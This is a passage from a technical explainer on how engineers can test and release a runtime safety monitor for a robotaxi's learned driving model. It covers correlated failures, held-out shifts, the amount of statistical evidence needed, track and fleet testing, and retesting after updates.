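The simple average gives an m of 30%. But nine in ten of the errors happen in fog, where the monitor misses 50% of them, so the true m is 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 10% = 46%. With b = 0.1, the car fails once per 195,000 km instead of once per 270,000 km. If the monitor were instead weak in clear weather and strong in fog, m would be only 14%. Popov and Strigini express the gap between the simple average and the true m as a covariance between how difficult a situation is for the program and how well the monitor does there. Nobody knows the sign of this covariance beforehand, so the simple average can't be used as a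 cautious estimate.

There are good reasons to expect a learned detector to fail in the same cases as the main model it monitors. If both were trained on the same recordings, and those include little fog, both may perform poorly in fog. A detector that uses the main model's features also lacks any information those features have lost. Suppose the main model misses 10% of pedestrians and the detector, tested alone, also misses 10%. Together they would miss 1% of pedestrians if their errors were independent, but 10% if they missed the same people, because the detector would catch none of the main model's misses.

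Engineers can reduce the overlap by giving the monitor a different sensor, different training data or a different method, but it is uncertain how much this helps. *Certified Control* (2021) argues that a second, different implementation adds less confidence than people often assume. It also argues that a conventional monitor would need sophisticated perception to both protect a car across a wide range of conditions and intervene only when necessary, which would make the monitor too complex to verify.

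Engineers have to measure how often the main model and the monitor fail together. They can run the main model on labelled recordings, collect its errors, and count how many the monitor misses in each condition. If the misses are concentrated in fog and exceed the allowed number, engineers should not release the car for use in fog.

### Hold out whole drives and whole kinds of shift

The recordings used for this count must be new to the detector. Most teams know to keep drives separate, as Advani and colleagues did by grouping related frames before splitting the data. Teams more easily forget that a new recording can still leak information if it repeats a situation from an earlier one.

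*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) shows how much a detector's score can depend on testing it under familiar conditions. The researchers trained a small failure predictor on the internal values of OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot arm, using simulated runs in which a black rectangle covered part of the camera image. The rectangle cut the arm's success rate from 57% to 17%. On separate runs with the same rectangle, tasks and starting positions, the predictor ranked moments shortly before a failure above earlier ones with an AUROC of 0.972. When the researchers shifted the camera image instead, the AUROC fell to 0.689.

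Even the lower figure comes from the same tasks and starting positions, so it may still be too high. Mahato and Ren describe their results as separating past failures, not as predicting failures in new trials. For a proper test, they recommend using new starting positions, random seeds, tasks and shifts.

For the robotaxi, engineers could remove every snow recording from the detector's training data and from the data they use to choose between designs, then test on snow. They could repeat this for other conditions, such as roadworks and night driving, refitting the detector each time. The worst result gives a more cautious estimate than the average of how the detector would handle an unanticipated change. The withheld change also has to cause errors. When Mahato and Ren altered the image's colours, all 100 trials succeeded, so there were no failures for the predictor to detect.

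If the detector's miss rate rises sharply on withheld shifts, the developer should not release a system that relies on it to detect unknown conditions. The developer might still defend a narrower claim, such as that the detector recognizes fog and rain, and test that claim separately.

### Fix the threshold and count encounters

Engineers should set the threshold on drives that they used neither for training nor for the final test, then record it with the software version. If they adjust the threshold after seeing the test results, the test drives become tuning data, and they need new drives for the final test.

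Testers also have to decide what counts as one result, such as a time step or a warning. In undisturbed trials, Mahato and Ren's best monitor was in alarm for only 2.63% of steps, but those steps belonged to an average of 3.32 separate warnings per trial. The number of warnings would matter much more to an operator who had to respond to each one. Both figures come from the same trials that the researchers used to set the threshold.

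In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) recommend counting each decision the monitor makes instead of each camera or lidar sample. In their invented example log, the monitor makes six successive decisions as a car approaches an object, from about 25 metres away to 21. It correctly stays silent twice, correctly intervenes twice, raises one false alarm and misses one danger.

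Counting decisions is better than counting samples, but the risk formula should treat those six as one encounter. The monitor caught the danger if its first correct alarm left enough time for the fallback. Likewise, a run of false alarms caused by one wet lens should count as one false alarm, with its duration recorded. Engineers need to write these rules before they see the results, because merging alarms afterwards can make almost any detector seem to raise few alarms.

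The log also has to distinguish misses from false alarms. In another example, Salako and Muhammad describe 50,000 decisions with two false alarms and two misses, so 99.992% were correct. If only ten of the decisions called for an intervention, the monitor missed 20% of them. If the log recorded only "four failures", the miss rate could be anywhere from 0% to 40%. Salako and Muhammad found that even a deliberately cautious analysis of such coarse data can produce dangerously optimistic claims. If the log can't separate the two kinds of failure, the developer should fix it before making any claim about m.

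### How much evidence is enough

If a monitor misses 1% of errors, the chance that it catches n independent errors in a row is 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 5% at n = 299. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%, a developer therefore needs the monitor to catch 299 errors in a row. At one error per 100,000 km, collecting that many errors takes about 30 million km of driving.

The calculation for false alarms is similar. If they occur at random an average of once per 1,000 hours, the chance of having none in T hours is exp(−T/1,000), which falls to 5% at about 3,000 hours.

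| Claim, with 95% confidence | Evidence needed, with no failures | Ordinary driving required |
|---|---|---|
| m is below 1% | 299 errors of the main model | 30 million km |
| m is below 5% | 59 errors of the main model | 5.9 million km |
| Fewer than one false alarm per 1,000 hours | 3,000 hours | 108,000 km at 36 km/h |

A hundred cars that each drive ten hours a day would collect the 3,000 hours in three days. At the same speed, they would need more than two years to drive 30 million km, and any change to the main model in that time would alter the errors being counted.

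A detector also has to be much better than the requirement to have a good chance of passing. If its true miss rate is 0.5%, half the limit, it will catch 299 errors in a row only about 22% of the time. The plan can allow one miss, but then the test needs 473 errors. The developer has to choose between these rules in advance, because extending a 299-error test after a miss gives a bad detector a second chance to pass.

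All these figures assume that the results are independent. Three days of driving by a hundred cars may all be in dry weather, and several cars can make the same mistake at the same roadworks. If the 299 errors came from about 30 places, and all the errors at any one place gave the same result, they would only support the claim that m is below about 10%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) develops statistical methods for cases where independence is in doubt.

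Counting serious crashes instead of testing the components is also impractical. The same paper takes one failure per 100 million miles as the level of an average human driver. By the calculation above, showing that a car is at least that safe would take about 300 million failure-free miles. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) notes that earlier studies of road mileage drew "sobering conclusions" about demonstrating safety before routine operation.

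### Connect the fallback and stage rare cases

Engineers can estimate m from errors on recordings, but they need a closed-loop test to estimate b. They usually start this test in simulation, where they count crashes, near misses and journeys the car fails to finish. They should include deliberate false alarms, for example by triggering the fallback in dense traffic when nothing is wrong, so that they can estimate h as well as b.

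To show that b is below 4%, the developer needs 74 independent activations without a failure. If the fallback creates a new kind of crash, such as stopping in front of a lorry, release should wait until engineers have changed the fallback and repeated the test.

The next test uses a real car on a closed track, with soft dummies, cones, artificial rain or an obstacle absent from the main model's training data. *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (2023) evaluated a runtime monitoring system in a laboratory and then on a test track.

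On a track, engineers can stage dangerous encounters instead of driving 10,000 km to meet each one. If the main model errs in 10% of staged encounters, they need about 2,990 encounters to collect 299 errors. At ten encounters an hour, that takes about 299 hours of testing instead of 30 million km of driving. Collecting the 59 errors needed for the 5% claim would take about 59 hours.

The saving depends on staged encounters causing the same kinds of errors, in the same proportions, as real ones. Popov and Strigini discuss a similar problem in tests where engineers insert faults into a computer to see how well its checker catches them. When the faults come from radiation, a stronger beam of the same kind produces more of them without changing their mix, so the result should apply to normal use. Inserted software faults, however, may have nothing in common with the program's real ones, in which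 case the checker could in principle catch anywhere between 0 and 100% of the real faults.

A track test with a dummy that always crosses at the same speed in good light is more like the test with inserted software faults than the radiation test. Engineers can make it more like the radiation test by taking positions, speeds and lighting from real near misses. They can also compare the errors on the track with the few they have from the road.

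| Way to reduce driving | What it provides | Assumption it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Staged encounters | Dangerous cases on demand, with a real car and real sensors | Staging doesn't change the mix of errors |
| Simulation | Thousands of closed-loop tests without risk | The main model and the monitor make the same errors on simulated scenes as on real ones |
| Importance sampling | Many tests of rare conditions, which engineers then weight by real frequency | Engineers know the real frequencies |
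| Replaying stored errors | A quick check of a new detector | The current main model still makes those errors |

With importance sampling, engineers test rare conditions more often than they occur, then use a weighted average of the results to estimate the real failure rate. If fog accounts for 1% of real encounters but 50% of tests, each result in fog gets a weight of 1/50 and each result in clear weather gets a weight of 99/50. If fog actually accounts for 2% of encounters, the contribution of fog failures to the estimate will be half what it should be.

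No statistical formula accounts for errors in these assumptions, so the developer needs to run some of the same tests with more than one method, for example by repeating a sample of the simulated tests on the track. If the monitor misses 3% of errors in simulation and 20% on the track, the simulated runs can't count towards the 299 until engineers find out why.

### Run the monitor silently in the fleet

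Next, the developer can install the monitor in cars on public roads without connecting it to the controls, and record when it would have raised an alarm during ordinary driving. This is the best source of evidence about false alarms, because the roads, weather and traffic are real and occur in their natural proportions. It also lets engineers replace the assumed values of L and f with measured ones.

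The results are easier to label when the monitor runs silently, without controlling the car. If the monitor would have intervened but the car carried on and passed the object at a safe distance, the alarm was probably false. Once the monitor controls the brakes, a safe outcome no longer shows whether braking was necessary. Evaluators then have to reconstruct what would have happened if the monitor had not braked, and Salako and Muhammad point out that the answer depends on the model used for the reconstruction. The same problem arises when a safety driver takes over.

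Salako and Muhammad recommend storing the software version, the synchronised inputs and the operating conditions with each decision. They cite a large American field trial of vehicle warning systems as a precedent. The trial recorded vehicle data ten times a second alongside video, and analysts sorted the results into valid alerts, false alerts, missed alerts and valid rejections.

If a fleet stores only the moments its monitor flags, engineers will never find the monitor's misses. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* recommends using flagged data for retraining and for building future test sets. This is sensible, but to estimate m, the cars must also save moments that the monitor did not flag. Hard braking, collisions and takeovers by safety drivers are good triggers for saving data, and a random sample of uneventful driving will include some of the misses that don't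 set off those triggers. Engineers should assign each drive to either training or testing when it arrives, so that no drive is used for both.

Silent running can stop a release even if the detector performs as expected. If the fleet has a dangerous encounter every 2,000 km instead of every 10,000 km, the failure rate is five times higher with the same values of f, m and b. False alarms can also stop a release. Under the no-failure rule, the detector does not pass if it raises even one false alarm in the planned 3,000 hours.

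### Release in limited conditions

Running a detector silently doesn't show how other drivers react when the car responds to an alarm, so the first release should be small. An operator might start with a few cars on slower roads in daylight, with enough remote staff to answer every request.

Developers can use the evidence so far to limit how much driving comes next. Salako and Muhammad describe confidence bootstrapping, in which safe operation at each stage supports a cautious prediction for a limited period ahead. In a simplified example, after 100,000 km without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about three per 100,000 km at 95% confidence. At that rate, the next 10,000 km would average 0.3 failures, and the next million km would average 30.

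*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) examines how much a vehicle's past driving shows about its safety in new conditions. Its example is a car that has driven through a city's winter without a failure and will now drive there in summer. The paper calculates the lowest confidence in the car's summer safety that is consistent with a few stated beliefs, including 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous for the car than winter.

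In one example, the claim is that the car fails in at most one in 1,000 summer scenarios. With 200 failure-free summer scenarios and no winter ones, confidence in the claim is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 winter scenarios raises it to 89.9%, as would adding about 120 summer scenarios. The gain levels off as more winter scenarios are added, so winter driving alone can never establish the claim about summer.

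This method is of limited use in a gradual release because it needs the new conditions to be no worse than the old ones, while a cautious operator starts with easy conditions and moves to harder ones. Kilometres driven on dry city streets would provide little evidence about a wet freeway, so the operator should expect to collect mostly new evidence there.

The operator should return to the previous stage if the detector misses an error that endangers somebody, even without a crash, or if alarms rise sharply. Hodge and colleagues recommend setting an update strategy before deployment that specifies the immediate response to such alerts, how to assess their impact and how to correct the cause.

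### Repeat the tests after each update

Retraining the main model changes its errors, and therefore m, even if the monitor stays the same. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) tested whether further training of the main model could make a car more dangerous. They trained a network to drive in the CARLA simulator and saved five versions as training progressed. The monitor, which was the same for all five, used lidar and non-learned software to detect obstacles and brake.

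Each version drove the same 2,400 scenarios without the monitor. The researchers then replayed each drive with the monitor on, but let it brake only in the last two seconds before a crash. This kept the sequence of events the same, so they could determine whether the monitor would have prevented that particular crash. They counted alerts before those two seconds as false alarms.

The table compares the two safest versions of the network at two of the four traffic levels. The share of crashes prevented corresponds to (1 − m) × (1 − b) in the risk formula.

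| Traffic and version | Crashes per km without monitor | Crashes prevented by monitor | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, version 2 | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Normal, version 5 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice as many vehicles, version 2 | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| Twice as many vehicles, version 5 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

With twice as many vehicles on the road, version 5 without the monitor crashed 26% less often than version 2, but the complete car, with the monitor, crashed 18% more often. The complete car was worse with version 5 at all four levels of traffic, although the difference in normal traffic was tiny. Further training had mostly removed the errors that the monitor could handle and left harder ones. This happened even though the monitor used separate sensors and a separate method.

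An engineer who assumed that the monitor was as effective with version 5 as with version 2 would have expected 0.107 crashes per km, averaged over the four levels. The actual rate was 0.174, so the estimate would have been 39% too low.

The simulated car crashed every few kilometres, and the replay method made it impossible for the monitor to cause a crash. Terrosi and colleagues therefore present the result as proof that the effect can happen, not as an estimate of how often it does. This is still enough reason not to reuse an old value of m without testing it. They recommend assessing the main model and the monitor together after every change to the learned component.

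Repeating the full plan would be very expensive for a company that updates its software every few weeks. *Transfer Assurance* notes that current practice would require a complete assessment and a new safety case after retraining, and argues that the effort should be proportional to the change. But a small change to the training data can affect a learned model unpredictably, so engineers can't use the amount of new data to judge how much an update changes the model.

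According to Popov and Strigini, a new version of the main model is certain not to make the whole system worse if it corrects some old errors and makes no new ones. Engineers can look for new errors by running both versions on the same large collection of recordings and simulated drives and finding the situations that only the new version gets wrong. The monitor's performance on those errors matters most.

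After an update, the developer could rerun all the recorded and simulated tests automatically, refit the detector if it uses the main model's features, and reset the threshold. The developer would then run a sample of track tests and run the new software silently for a period, with the old software still in control. If new errors are few and the monitor catches them, the limited release can be short. If the complete car does worse than before in any important condition, the update should not go out, even if the main model's score has improved.
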